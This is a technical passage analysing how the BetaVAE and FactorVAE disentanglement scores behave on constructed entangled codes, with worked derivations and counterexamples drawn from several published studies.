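Both scores can be perfect for an entangled representation, but for different reasons. A perfect BetaVAE score means that one can tell from the difference vector which factor was fixed, and any consistent imbalance in the weights makes this possible. A perfect FactorVAE score means that a different dimension for each factor loses the largest fraction of its variance when that factor is fixed. This fraction can be small, and the rest of the dimension's variance can come from any source.

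The two scores can also disagree when there are as many dimensions as factors. In the code $(z_1 + 2z_2,\; z_1 - 2z_2)$, position accounts for a 0.2 share of the variance in both dimensions, so the FactorVAE vote is a tie and the score is 50%. The BetaVAE score is practically 1, because both entries of the difference vector are about twice as large when position is fixed as when size is fixed.

A high BetaVAE score doesn't require dimensions that line up with the factors, which makes PCA's 85% score in the original β-VAE paper less surprising. The rule doesn't apply directly to PCA, though, because its components are weighted sums of pixels, not of factors.

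### Limited batches and regularised classifiers

The general rules assume large batches. With two factors this made no difference to the rotated code, but with three factors two of them remain free, and their variances fluctuate separately. Consider a rotation of three Gaussian factors:

$$\begin{aligned} c_1 &= 0.72\,z_1 + 0.62\,z_2 - 0.33\,z_3 \\ c_2 &= -0.33\,z_1 + 0.72\,z_2 + 0.62\,z_3 \\ c_3 &= 0.62\,z_1 - 0.33\,z_2 + 0.72\,z_3 \end{aligned}$$

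The shares of $z_1$ in the three dimensions are 0.51, 0.11 and 0.38, and the other two factors have the same shares in a different order. Each factor has its largest share in a different dimension, so the FactorVAE score is 1 in large batches. When $z_1$ is fixed, the variances are 0.49, 0.89 and 0.62 on average. In batches of 64, the third dimension has a lower variance than the first about 6% of the time, which gives a score of about 0.94. With 256 pictures per batch, the score is above 0.99. Small batches thus lower the score of a mixed code somewhat, but not that of a clean code, because a variance of 0 stays 0 in a batch of any size. The score is therefore slightly more informative at small batch sizes, though only when the shares are close.

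The BetaVAE score has a further complication. The standard implementation described by Locatello and colleagues uses logistic regression with default options, which include a penalty on large weights. For two factors, the classifier minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \sum_{i} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot d_i + b)}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the difference vector of training batch $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if position was fixed and −1 if size was fixed, $w$ contains the weights and $b$ is the constant. With 10,000 training batches from the 40-degree code, the best weights are about −24 and 24. A typical batch with position fixed then gets a probability of about 96% for position. The score counts only which factor comes out ahead, so it is still 1.

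The penalty matters when the numbers in the code are small. Dividing the whole 40-degree code by 100 leaves the two entries of a difference vector only about 0.0014 apart. Larger weights could make up for this, but the penalty keeps them near 3.5, so $w \cdot d$ is about 0.005. The constant $b$ adjusts to whichever label was more common in the training batches and is typically around 0.02 in size. Because $b$ is usually larger than $w \cdot d$, the classifier predicts the same factor nearly every time and the score falls to about 50%. A clean code divided by 100 still scores 1, because its entries differ by about eight times as much. At this scale the BetaVAE score would detect the rotation, but only by accident, and codes from trained VAEs are rarely this small.

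Stopping training early has a similar effect, since the weights usually start small and need time to grow. A mixed code needs larger weights than a clean one before the classifier gets the close cases right. This is probably part of why Kim and Mnih saw the score rise with training time.

Entangled codes from trained networks often score well below 1, so the rules for linear mixing don't describe what networks learn. The SlowVAE paper replaced the assumption that breaks the rotation symmetry with a Gaussian one. With this change, the average BetaVAE score on a version of 2D Shapes fell from 100% to between 64% and 87%, depending on a setting, and the FactorVAE score fell from 97.5% to between 45% and 64%. Those networks may have lost factors or mixed them nonlinearly, and either can lower the scores.

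### Can the classifier undo the mixing?

Entangled codes may also get high BetaVAE scores because the classifier can do some of the demixing itself. The SlowVAE paper raises this objection in Appendix C.2 and concludes that a high score does not directly indicate identifiability, meaning recovery of the true factors, especially if the factors depend on each other.

For two rotated factors, one can write the demixing down. The inverse rotation recovers position as $\cos\theta\, c_1 - \sin\theta\, c_2$. Applying the same weights to the difference vector gives

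$$\cos\theta\,(m\sin\theta) - \sin\theta\,(m\cos\theta) = 0$$

when position is fixed, and $m\cos 2\theta$ when size is fixed. The classifier can therefore turn the difference vector of a mixed code into a quantity that is zero exactly when position is fixed, as it would be for a clean dimension. Dependence between the factors plays no part in this.

However, demixing is not needed for a perfect score and does not explain it in general. At 40 degrees, the classifier can succeed by comparing the two entries as they are. With more than one free factor, it usually cannot demix, because the absolute value of a sum is not the sum of the absolute values. The nearest-point rule still works in that case. The FactorVAE score is also 1, although its classifier has no weights with which to demix.

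Appendix C.2 only describes how to compute the FactorVAE score and raises no such objection to it. It contains no worked example for either score, and the paper's experiments on artificially mixed factors use a measure based on correlations. The 40-degree code shows that replacing the linear classifier does not solve the problem, though a reader could easily conclude that it does.

Identifiability also comes in several strengths. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, distinguish recovering the factors up to reordering and rescaling from the weaker standard of recovering them up to any invertible linear map (plus a constant). In their example, the factors are the temperature, resistance, current and voltage of an electrical circuit. A code that lists these four quantities in different units meets the stronger standard. If each number in the code is instead a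 different weighted sum of all four, and the quantities can be solved for from these sums, the code meets only the weaker standard. They call such a code "linearly entangled". They argue that every measure implicitly targets one such standard and gives systematically wrong results when used for another.

The paper's way of setting the amount of mixing also has trouble with rotations. It uses the condition number of the matrix, which is the ratio between its largest and smallest stretch. According to the paper, a condition number of 1 gives back the unmixed code. But a rotation does not stretch anything, so its condition number is 1 at every angle, including 40 degrees.

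Joshi and colleagues examined other measures, which also give different verdicts on the 40-degree code, and did not include the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores. By the rules derived above, these two scores match neither standard:

| Code | Recovers factors up to order and scale | Recovers factors up to an invertible linear map | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of two factors | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
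| Rotation by 40° | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation by 45° | No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $(2z_1 - z_2 - z_3,\; 2z_2 - z_1 - z_3,\; 2z_3 - z_1 - z_2)$ | No | No | 1 | 1 |

The rotation by 40 degrees should get less than full marks on a measure of the stronger standard, but even the rotation by 45 degrees should get full marks on a measure of the weaker one, because one can still solve for both factors. The code in the last row fails both standards. Adding the same amount to all three factors leaves it unchanged, so two hearts have the same code if one is further right, larger and more rotated than the other by equal amounts. The code still gets perfect BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, because each factor has a share of 2/3 in its own dimension and only 1/6 in each of the others.

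## Three nearly identical sums, and a code that switches between factors

Sepliarskaia and colleagues say that any measure of disentanglement should give a high score to every code that has the property it targets, and a low score to every code that lacks it. For the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, they took the property to be that a change in one dimension corresponds to a change in one factor, while the dimension stays relatively invariant to the other factors, which is a slightly looser statement of modularity.

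The conditions cover every code, so a single counterexample is enough to show that a score fails one of them. Both scores fail both conditions. *How Not to Measure Disentanglement*, a shorter version from 2021, repeats the counterexamples with the same numbers but leaves out a replacement measure that the longer version proposes.

The conditions set no threshold between "high" and "low", and they give no rule for a code that is only slightly mixed, such as one rotated by one degree. These gaps would matter for a borderline case, but the counterexamples are heavily mixed codes that score 1 or just below.

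### Three sums that are almost the same

The counterexample for the FactorVAE score has three independent Gaussian factors with mean 0 and variance 1, which we can again call position, size and orientation. The code is

$$\begin{aligned} c_1 &= 0.5\,z_1 + 0.4\,z_2 + 0.5\,z_3 \\ c_2 &= 0.4\,z_1 + 0.5\,z_2 + 0.5\,z_3 \\ c_3 &= 0.4\,z_1 + 0.4\,z_2 + 0.6\,z_3. \end{aligned}$$

Any two of these dimensions have a correlation of about 0.985, so the code is close to one number written down three times. With 10,000 training points and batches of 128 pictures, Sepliarskaia and colleagues report a FactorVAE score of 1. The weight shares explain why:

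| Dimension | Share of position | Share of size | Share of orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | **0.38** | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| $c_2$ | 0.24 | **0.38** | 0.38 |
| $c_3$ | 0.24 | 0.24 | **0.53** |

The largest share in each column, in bold, decides the vote, and these three shares are in different dimensions. The majority rule therefore assigns $c_1$ to position, although orientation has exactly the same weight in $c_1$. A heart one standard deviation to the right of average has $c_1 = 0.5$, and so does a centred heart turned by one standard deviation.

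One can still solve for the factors, but the solution is sensitive to small errors. Position is $7.1\,c_1 - 2.9\,c_2 - 3.6\,c_3$, so an error of 0.1 in $c_1$, about an eighth of its standard deviation, moves the estimated position by 0.7 standard deviations.

### Why narrow margins survive batch noise

When position is fixed, the variances after division are 0.62, 0.76 and 0.76. In a batch of 128, each is typically off by 0.08 to 0.10. If these errors were independent, the wrong dimension would have the lowest variance in an average of nearly one batch in five across the three factors, and the score would be about 0.82.

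The errors are not independent, because all three dimensions vary through the same two free factors. If size and orientation happen to vary a lot in one batch, all three variances go up. Let $v$ be the variance of size within the batch and $k$ the covariance of size and orientation. Subtracting the variance of $c_1$ from that of $c_2$ then leaves

$$\frac{0.09\,v + 0.10\,k}{0.66}.$$

The variance of orientation cancels. $c_2$ would win the vote by mistake only if $k$ were below $-0.9\,v$, meaning that larger hearts in the batch happened to be turned much further one way. With 128 pictures, $k/v$ is typically within 0.09 of zero, so a mistake would require a deviation ten times the usual size. Mistakes are similarly unlikely in the other comparisons, and even batches of ten pictures would give a score of about 0.99.

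The sums could be far more alike than this. Suppose each dimension is a sum of all three factors, with a weight of 1.01 on its own factor and 1 on the other two. The correlation between dimensions is then 0.99997, and each dimension's own factor accounts for 0.338 of its variance, against 0.331 for each of the others. The score is still 1, even with batches of 64, because making the dimensions more alike reduces the noise in the comparison between them as fast as it reduces the margin.

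β-VAE would probably not learn a code like this, since its training penalty favours independent dimensions. Anyone who computed the correlations would also notice the problem at once. The 40-degree rotation is harder to catch in this respect, because its two dimensions are uncorrelated.

### A code that tosses a coin

In the counterexample for the BetaVAE score, each dimension copies one of two factors, chosen with equal probability, rather than taking a weighted sum. The three factors are uniformly distributed. Dimension 1 copies position or size, dimension 2 copies size or orientation, and dimension 3 copies position or orientation.

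The code (0.2, 0.7, 0.9) could belong to a heart with position 0.2, size 0.7 and orientation 0.9, or to one with size 0.2, orientation 0.7 and position 0.9. The two can't be told apart from the code, even though it contains all three factors in both cases. In the other six of the eight possible outcomes of the three tosses, two dimensions copy the same factor and one factor is missing.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues again used 10,000 training points and a batch size of 128, and report an accuracy of 0.9967. The following explanation assumes that the factors lie between 0 and 1 and that each dimension's coin is tossed separately for each picture. When position is fixed, there is a 1/4 probability that dimension 1 copies it for both pictures of a pair, which makes the difference 0. Otherwise, the difference is between two unrelated values and averages 1/3. The overall average is therefore 3/4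 of 1/3, or 0.25. Dimension 3 has the same average, while dimension 2, which never copies position, stays at 0.33.

| Fixed factor | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Size | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Orientation | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Fixing each factor lowers the entries for a different pair of dimensions, so the three patterns are distinct and the classifier only has to find the largest entry. That entry belongs to the one dimension that contains no information about the fixed factor.

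With 128 pairs, the gap of 0.083 between a lowered entry and an untouched one is about 2.9 times its typical error. That gives an accuracy of about 99.6%, close to the reported figure. With the standard 64 pairs, the accuracy would be about 96%. The experiment seems to have used a separate toss for each picture, because if both pictures in a pair shared one toss, the lowered entries would be 0.17 and the classifier would practically never be wrong.

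The FactorVAE score handles this code much better. Fixing position lowers the variance of dimensions 1 and 3 equally, so they split the votes, and the majority rule can credit each dimension with only one of the two factors it copies. That alone would limit the score to about 50%. The actual score is only a little over 40%, because fixing a factor near the end of its range can raise the variance of the dimensions that copy it, since they jump between that fixed value and the values of another factor.

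The three sums, which get a perfect FactorVAE score, also get a perfect BetaVAE score once the batches are large enough, because their three average difference vectors are distinct. The sums alone would have been enough to show that both scores break the second condition.

One could object that a real network doesn't toss coins. Many do produce random codes, but the standard implementation scores the mean of the distribution, which removes the randomness. Here the mean is

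$$\left(\frac{z_1+z_2}{2},\; \frac{z_2+z_3}{2},\; \frac{z_1+z_3}{2}\right).$$

This is an ordinary linear mixing in which every dimension contains two factors in equal parts. By the same kind of calculation, its BetaVAE score is above 99% with 64 pairs. So the high score does not depend on the coin tosses, though they make the example more striking.

### A disentangled code with a low score

The first condition fails because a modular code can still lose several factors, which lowers both scores. Sepliarskaia and colleagues diagram such a code and give both scores as 3/K.

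The two values must differ slightly if every dimension copies a factor. By the formulas for missing factors, a code that copies three of ten factors has a FactorVAE score of 3/10 but a BetaVAE score of 4/10. The argument still holds, since 40% is a low score for a code whose three dimensions each copy a factor perfectly.

Whether the low score is a fault is less clear. Someone reading such a code will never mistake size for position, but will learn nothing about the other seven factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues want a disentangled code to contain nearly all the information about the factors, and they build this requirement into the replacement measure in the longer version of their paper. By that standard the low score is right, and it counts as an error only if one judges the scores purely on modularity.

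### Do the counterexamples depend on the definition?

The dimensions of these codes are not "relatively invariant" to other factors under any reading of "relatively", even one that allows some response to them. In the three sums, $c_1$ responds to orientation exactly as strongly as to position, and in the coin-tossing code every dimension depends equally on its two factors.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues use nearly the same definition of disentanglement as Kim and Mnih do in the paper that introduced the FactorVAE score.

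Other criticisms of the scores depend more on how disentanglement is defined. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) compares the BetaVAE score with a new measure on 200 β-VAE models and examines those on which the two disagree most. In one of them, two dimensions both depend on rotation and mirror each other. The paper calls the BetaVAE score mistaken because it does not require a single dimension per factor. That requirement is compactness, so this objection would not persuade someone who cares only about modularity, though the example of the three sums should.

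Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) pose a more serious challenge in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. They base their definition on the ways the world can change. In their example, an object on a grid can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour, and each type of change leaves the other properties alone. A representation is disentangled if the space of codes splits into independent parts, called subspaces, and each type of change affects only its own subspace. The subspaces need not line up with the dimensions of the code. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) repeats that the definition assumes no particular basis, or choice of axes, for each subspace.

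Under this definition, the three sums are disentangled, so a perfect score for this code would be correct. Moving a heart one standard deviation to the right always adds (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) to its code. Enlarging it by one standard deviation adds (0.4, 0.5, 0.4), and turning it adds (0.5, 0.5, 0.6). The three directions are close together, but none is a linear combination of the other two, so each type of change moves the code along its own line.

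Higgins and colleagues also write that their definition preserves modularity, which they describe as a single dimension encoding no more than one factor. The three sums lack that property. These two statements are consistent only if one first replaces the code's dimensions with new axes along the three directions. Someone who knows the factors can find these axes, but someone who reads the code one number at a time, as the model outputs it, doesn't have them. The stricter definition is therefore the relevant one for that kind of interpretability.

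The scores would still be wrong under the looser definition. That definition requires each state of the world to have one definite code, which the coin-tossing code lacks, so its BetaVAE score of 0.9967 is still too high. A rotation by 45 degrees counts as disentangled under the looser definition, but both scores are at chance level. The code $(2z_1 - z_2 - z_3,\; 2z_2 - z_1 - z_3,\; 2z_3 - z_1 - z_2)$ does not count as disentangled, because the directions for the three factors add up to zero and so are not independent, yet both scores are perfect.

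## Codes built to be mixed by a known amount

Each dimension of the averaged coin-tossing code contains two factors in equal parts. This code lies at one end of a scale, and at the other end each dimension copies a single factor. Carbonneau and colleagues moved a code along such a scale to see how the scores from different measures change as the code becomes less modular.

They used eight independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1, and eight dimensions:

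$$c_k = (1-\alpha)\,z_k + \alpha\,z_{k-1}.$$

Each dimension blends its own factor with a neighbouring one, and $c_1$ wraps around to use $z_8$. At α = 0 the code copies the factors. At α = 0.5 each dimension is the average of two factors. Above 0.5 the neighbour has more weight, and at α = 1 the code copies the factors again, shifted by one place. Carbonneau and colleagues drew 20,000 points for each code and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. They sorted each factor into ten equal bins and treated values in the same bin as equal. A "fixed" factor therefore keeps about 1% of its usual variance, which is too little to matter here.

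They expected a measure of modularity to fall steadily as α grows. The BetaVAE score stayed perfect all the way to α = 0.5.

### Why the BetaVAE score doesn't fall

Each factor appears in two dimensions, so fixing it lowers two entries of the difference vector. At α = 0.5 an entry averages 0.23 when both of its factors vary and 0.17 when one of them is fixed:

| Fixed factor | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | c₅ to c₈ |
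|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | **0.17** | **0.17** | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| $z_2$ | 0.23 | **0.17** | **0.17** | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| $z_3$ | 0.23 | 0.23 | **0.17** | **0.17** | 0.23 |

No two factors share the same pair of dimensions. Carbonneau and colleagues attribute the perfect score to this, because the classifier only has to find the pair with the lowest differences. A linear classifier can do this if its total for factor $k$ is minus the sum of entries $k$ and $k+1$. The right factor then gets −0.33, its two neighbours on the circle get −0.40 and the other five get −0.47. With 64 pairs per batch, random variation gives a neighbour a higher total than the right factor about 1% of the time, so the score is about 99%. Larger batches bring it to 100%.

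The argument fails when there are only two factors. At α = 0.5, both dimensions equal $(z_1+z_2)/2$, so fixing either factor lowers both entries equally and the score drops to 50%, the chance level. With three or more factors, the pairs are all different.

### The FactorVAE score as a step

Fixing $z_k$ removes a fraction $(1-\alpha)^2/((1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2)$ of the variance of $c_k$ and a fraction $\alpha^2/((1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2)$ of the variance of $c_{k+1}$. When α is below 0.5, the fraction removed from $c_k$ is larger, so in large batches $c_k$ gets every vote for $z_k$ and the score is 1.

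| α | Share of own factor | Share of neighbour | FactorVAE score, large batches | FactorVAE score, batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Small batches make the step slightly less sharp. The two competing dimensions vary through different free factors, $z_{k-1}$ in one and $z_{k+1}$ in the other, so their errors don't cancel as they did for the rotation of two factors. But even in batches of 64, the score barely changes until the neighbour's share passes 40%.

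At α = 0.5, $c_k$ and $c_{k+1}$ tie. Each factor is fixed in about 1,250 of the 10,000 training batches, and its two dimensions get about 625 votes each. Every dimension therefore gets about 625 votes for each of its two factors, and the majority rule assigns it to the one with slightly more. Chance may assign two dimensions to one factor and none to another, but this doesn't affect the total. Each dimension's assignment is correct for about 625 batches, so the eight dimensions together are correct for about 5,000 of the 10,000, an accuracy of 0.5. Rescaled so that the chance level of 1/8 becomes 0, this is 0.43.

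Carbonneau and colleagues likewise report that measures of this family keep giving high scores to the imperfect codes. They single out the BetaVAE score as the worst case because it is still perfect at α = 0.5.

Before running any experiments, Carbonneau and colleagues listed what a good measure should do, and one requirement was that it change linearly with the property it measures. The worst case they named was a measure that behaves like a step function, because comparing two models with the same score would then be meaningless. In large batches, the FactorVAE score is a step function of α. Codes with α = 0.1 and α = 0.45 both score 1, although the neighbour contributes 1% of each dimension's variance in the first and 40% in the second. In their summary table, Carbonneau and colleagues credit neither the BetaVAE score nor the FactorVAE score with measuring modularity, the property both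 were designed to measure.

The score drops at α = 0.5 because of the tie, not because each factor's signal is weak. Another of their experiments replaces the neighbour with random noise, so that $c_k = (1-\alpha)z_k + \alpha n_k$. At α = 0.5, fixing $z_k$ again leaves half the variance of $c_k$. The other seven dimensions keep all of their variance, so $c_k$ has the lowest variance and the FactorVAE score stays close to 1. The score should stay high here, since noise makes a code less explicit but not less modular.

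### What the code loses at the tie

Carbonneau and colleagues designed the experiment to reduce modularity and compactness while leaving explicitness perfect. For every α below 0.5 it does. At exactly 0.5, with eight factors, it doesn't quite. If one raises $z_1$, $z_3$, $z_5$ and $z_7$ by 0.1 and lowers the other four by 0.1, every dimension averages one raised and one lowered factor, and the code stays the same. One therefore cannot recover the alternating sum

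$$z_1 - z_2 + z_3 - z_4 + z_5 - z_6 + z_7 - z_8$$

from the code, and the mixing matrix has no inverse.

For an even number of factors, the matrix gradually becomes harder to invert accurately as α approaches 0.5. Its condition number, which Joshi and colleagues use to set the amount of mixing, is $1/(1-2\alpha)$, which is 5 at α = 0.4 and 50 at α = 0.49. At α = 0.49, an error in the code can therefore grow up to fiftyfold when one solves for the factors. With an odd number of factors, the matrix still has an inverse at α = 0.5, because raising and lowering cannot alternate all the way around the circle of factors. The three-factor version, the averaged coin-tossing code, therefore loses no information.

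The loss is easy to miss because a linear regression on the eight-factor code still recovers 7/8 of each factor's variance. For one of their measures, Carbonneau and colleagues rate explicitness as 1 minus six times the mean squared error. The error here is 1/8 of the factor's variance, which is 1/12, so the rating is about 0.94. This explains why the explicitness measures could stay high, as they report. At this point the BetaVAE score is perfect even though the code is as mixed as this construction allows and has lost information.

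*Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (Julka, Wang and Granitzer, 2024) later repeated the test with six factors and a new measure. The explicitness part of this measure divides the information in the whole code about a factor by the factor's entropy. Because six is even, the code loses the alternating sum of the factors, and a linear regression recovers 5/6 of each factor's variance. Explicitness drops when two dimensions represent a factor equally, which seems to reflect this loss.

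Julka and colleagues also conclude that the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores fail completely on this test and show no difference as the code becomes mixed. The derivation supports this for α below 0.5. At the exact tie, however, it predicts a FactorVAE score of about one half, so their conclusion is probably too harsh on FactorVAE, unless their implementation treats near-ties differently.

Their other test uses eight small codes that have or lack each of the three properties. The FactorVAE score is 1.00 for all four modular codes and between 0.55 and 0.67 for the four that put two factors into one dimension. Julka and colleagues consider these lower values too high, but guessing between two factors already gives 0.50, so 0.55 is only slightly better than chance.

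The score must fall below 1 if two factors share a dimension and neither is encoded in any other, as with the code that merged position and size.

### Ten constructed codes

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) tested measures on a wider range of codes in *Enriching Disentanglement*. They derived their own measures from logical definitions and needed examples whose properties they knew in advance. Their examples use three factors, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 1,331 combinations.

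Their definition of modularity differs from the one used so far. A code has three parts, one for each factor, and a part can contain several numbers. The code is modular if each part depends only on its own factor. The brackets in the table group the numbers in each part.

| Name | Code | Modular by parts | Modular number by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | Rotate, take exponentials, then do both again and rescale | No | No |
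| Rotation | Random rotation of $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$ | No | No |
| Duplicate | $(z_1,z_2,z_3),\ (z_1,z_2,z_3),\ z_3$ | No | Yes |
| Complement | $(z_2,z_3),\ (z_1,z_3),\ (z_1,z_2)$ | No | Yes |
| Misalignment | $z_2,\ z_3,\ z_1$ | No | Yes |
| Redundancy | $(z_1,-z_1),\ z_2,\ z_3$ | Yes | Yes |
| Contraction | $0.01z_1,\ 0.01z_2,\ 0.01z_3$ | Yes | Yes |
| Nonlinear | $z_1^2,\ z_2^2,\ z_3^2$ | Yes | Yes |
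| Constant | $0,\ 0,\ 0$ | Yes | Yes |
| Random | Numbers unrelated to the factors | No | Yes, since none contains a factor |

Whether the duplicate code counts as disentangled depends on how its numbers are grouped. Its first part contains all three factors, so it fails the definition by parts. But each of its seven numbers copies exactly one factor, so a perfect score is wrong under the definition by parts and correct if each number is judged separately. Only the entanglement and rotation codes contain numbers that mix factors, so only these two can show whether a score detects mixing within individual numbers.

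For four of the codes, the table below compares the scores that Zhang and Sugiyama report with the FactorVAE scores expected under two rules. The majority vote is the rule that Kim and Mnih defined. The position rule uses no vote and predicts the factor whose position matches that of the number that varies least. For example, it predicts the third factor if the third number varies least.

| Code | BetaVAE score, reported | FactorVAE score, reported | Expected with position rule | Expected with majority vote |
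|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.96 | 0.34 | 1/3 on average | 2/3 or 1 |
| Duplicate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Misalignment | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Redundancy | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1/3 | 1 |

A majority vote cannot produce the FactorVAE score of 0.00 for the misalignment code. Among the batches that select a given dimension, the most common of the K factors accounts for at least 1/K, so the score is at least 1/K apart from sampling error, or 0.33 with three factors. The misalignment code only copies the factors in a different order, so it should score 1.

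The position rule, by contrast, reproduces the reported values. In the misalignment code, fixing $z_1$ makes the third number constant, so the rule predicts $z_3$, and it is wrong in the same way for the other two factors. In the redundancy code, the extra copy of $z_1$ pushes $z_2$ into third place and $z_3$ into fourth. If the rule picks the earlier of two equally constant numbers, it is then right only when $z_1$ is fixed. In the duplicate code, the first three numbers are in the right order. A random rotation has no preferred order, so the rule is right a third of the time on average.

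Zhang and Sugiyama describe both existing scores as training a classifier to predict the fixed factor, so the position rule is an inference from the numbers. Two further results support it. For models trained on 3D Cars, a dataset with three factors, they report FactorVAE scores between 0.20 and 0.22, again below chance. Carbonneau and colleagues found that a code containing every factor twice had a FactorVAE score of 1.0, as a majority vote should give for redundant copies.

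The rotation code's FactorVAE score of 0.34 is therefore poor evidence that the metric detects rotations. Under the position rule, a code that copies the three factors in a random order gets the same score on average. The BetaVAE score doesn't depend on the order, because its classifier learns which entries go with which factor. The rotation code's BetaVAE score of 0.96 looks like a nearly perfect score slightly lowered by batch noise.

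In a thought experiment, Carbonneau and colleagues rotate a perfect code and predict that existing measures will not rate it as modular. They regard this as a weakness because they think a measure should correct for the rotation. The BetaVAE score does rate such a code highly, but not because it corrects for the rotation.

### Where the two scores part

With a majority vote, the FactorVAE score of any three-factor rotation is at least 2/3 in large batches. The squared weights in a rotation matrix add up to 1 along every row and down every column, so the largest in each column is at least 1/3. A single dimension could win all three votes only if its three squared weights were each exactly 1/3, which would require every other squared weight in the matrix to be 1/3 too. No rotation of three factors has such weights, so at least two dimensions receive votes.

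A score of exactly 2/3 is possible. Consider this rotation of three Gaussian factors:

$$\begin{aligned} c_1 &= 0.77\,z_1 + 0.64\,z_2 \\ c_2 &= -0.49\,z_1 + 0.59\,z_2 + 0.64\,z_3 \\ c_3 &= 0.41\,z_1 - 0.49\,z_2 + 0.77\,z_3. \end{aligned}$$

| Dimension | Share of $z_1$ | Share of $z_2$ | Share of $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | **0.59** | **0.41** | 0.00 |
| $c_2$ | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| $c_3$ | 0.17 | 0.24 | **0.59** |

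The largest share in each column is in bold. $c_1$ gets the most votes for both $z_1$ and $z_2$, so the FactorVAE score is 2/3. The BetaVAE score is 1 in large batches because the average difference vectors, (0.73, 0.98, 1.03), (0.86, 0.91, 0.98) and (1.13, 0.86, 0.73), are all distinct.

With more than two factors, one dimension can have the largest share of two of them without the tie that the two-factor case requires. The FactorVAE score then falls, but the BetaVAE score does not. The neighbour-mixing code avoids this until α = 0.5 because its symmetry ensures that a different dimension has the largest share of each factor.

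A reader cannot tell from the lower score alone whether the model has mixed its factors or omitted one. The code $(z_1, z_3)$, which is perfectly modular but omits $z_2$, also gets a FactorVAE score of 2/3.

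## Codes with a thousand dimensions and untrained networks

The FactorVAE score falls when the same dimension has the largest share of two factors, as in the rotation that scored 2/3. This happens easily when a code has about as many dimensions as factors. With a thousand dimensions, a different dimension nearly always has the largest share of each factor, so the score rises even though the typical dimension is as mixed as before.

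Codes this large are normal in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same picture. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* applied existing disentanglement measures to such networks. Its appendix contains two constructed codes and a test of an untrained network, all relevant to how a code's size affects its BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores.

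### Two factors, a thousand mixed dimensions

The first code has two independent factors, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and any number of dimensions D:

$$c_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}z_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}z_2, \qquad c_2 = \tfrac{2}{3}z_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}z_2, \qquad c_3 = \dots = c_D = \tfrac{1}{2}(z_1 + z_2).$$

Every dimension mixes both factors. The study compares the raw variances, which are 1/9, 1/36 and 1/16 when $z_1$ is fixed. The FactorVAE score first divides them by the overall variances, which are 5/36 for the first two dimensions and 1/8 for the rest:

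| Fixed factor | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ to $c_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.8 | **0.2** | 0.5 |
| $z_2$ | **0.2** | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With or without the division, $c_2$ gets all the votes for $z_1$ and $c_1$ gets all the votes for $z_2$, so the FactorVAE score is 1. As with the rotation of two factors, small batches cause no errors. In a thousand-dimensional version, the other 998 dimensions never receive a vote. The variance cut-off doesn't remove them, because they vary about as much as the first two.

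For the BetaVAE score, let $m$ be the fraction of pairs in a batch whose free factor differs. The difference vector starts with $2m/3$ and $m/3$ when $z_1$ is fixed, and with $m/3$ and $2m/3$ when $z_2$ is fixed. All later entries are $m/2$ in both cases. The first two entries are enough for the classifier to identify the fixed factor, so the score is again 1 for a code of any size.

In the second code, the first two dimensions each encode one factor, and the rest are averages as before: $c_1 = z_1$, $c_2 = z_2$ and $c_3 = \dots = c_D = \tfrac{1}{2}(z_1+z_2)$. With $z_1$ fixed, the variances are 0 for $c_1$, 1 for $c_2$ and 0.5 for each of the others, and both scores are again perfect.

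Whether that is a mistake depends on what one wants from the code. The code as a whole is badly entangled, since 998 of its 1,000 dimensions respond to both factors. But someone who knew which two dimensions to read could ignore the rest, and the study argues that a disentangled subset of a large code is worth having. The FactorVAE votes also identify those two dimensions, since no others receive any.

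The votes are just as decisive for the first code, where the two winning dimensions are mixed as well. Only the smallest variance distinguishes the two codes, at 0 in one and 0.2 in the other.

### How likely is a lucky dimension?

The study calls a dimension that wins the vote for a factor a "lucky dimension" and argues that larger codes are more likely to contain one. A rough calculation shows how quickly the odds improve. Suppose a code consists of random weighted sums of five factors, all equally strong. Treat the winner for each factor as an independent draw in which every dimension has the same chance. The probability that all five winners differ is then

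$$\frac{D(D-1)(D-2)(D-3)(D-4)}{D^5}.$$

Under the same assumption, the average score is the expected number of different winning dimensions divided by five. The last column of the table gives a factor's median share of its winning dimension, assuming the weights follow a bell curve.

| Dimensions | Chance that all five winners differ | Average FactorVAE score | Median share in the winning dimension |
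|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

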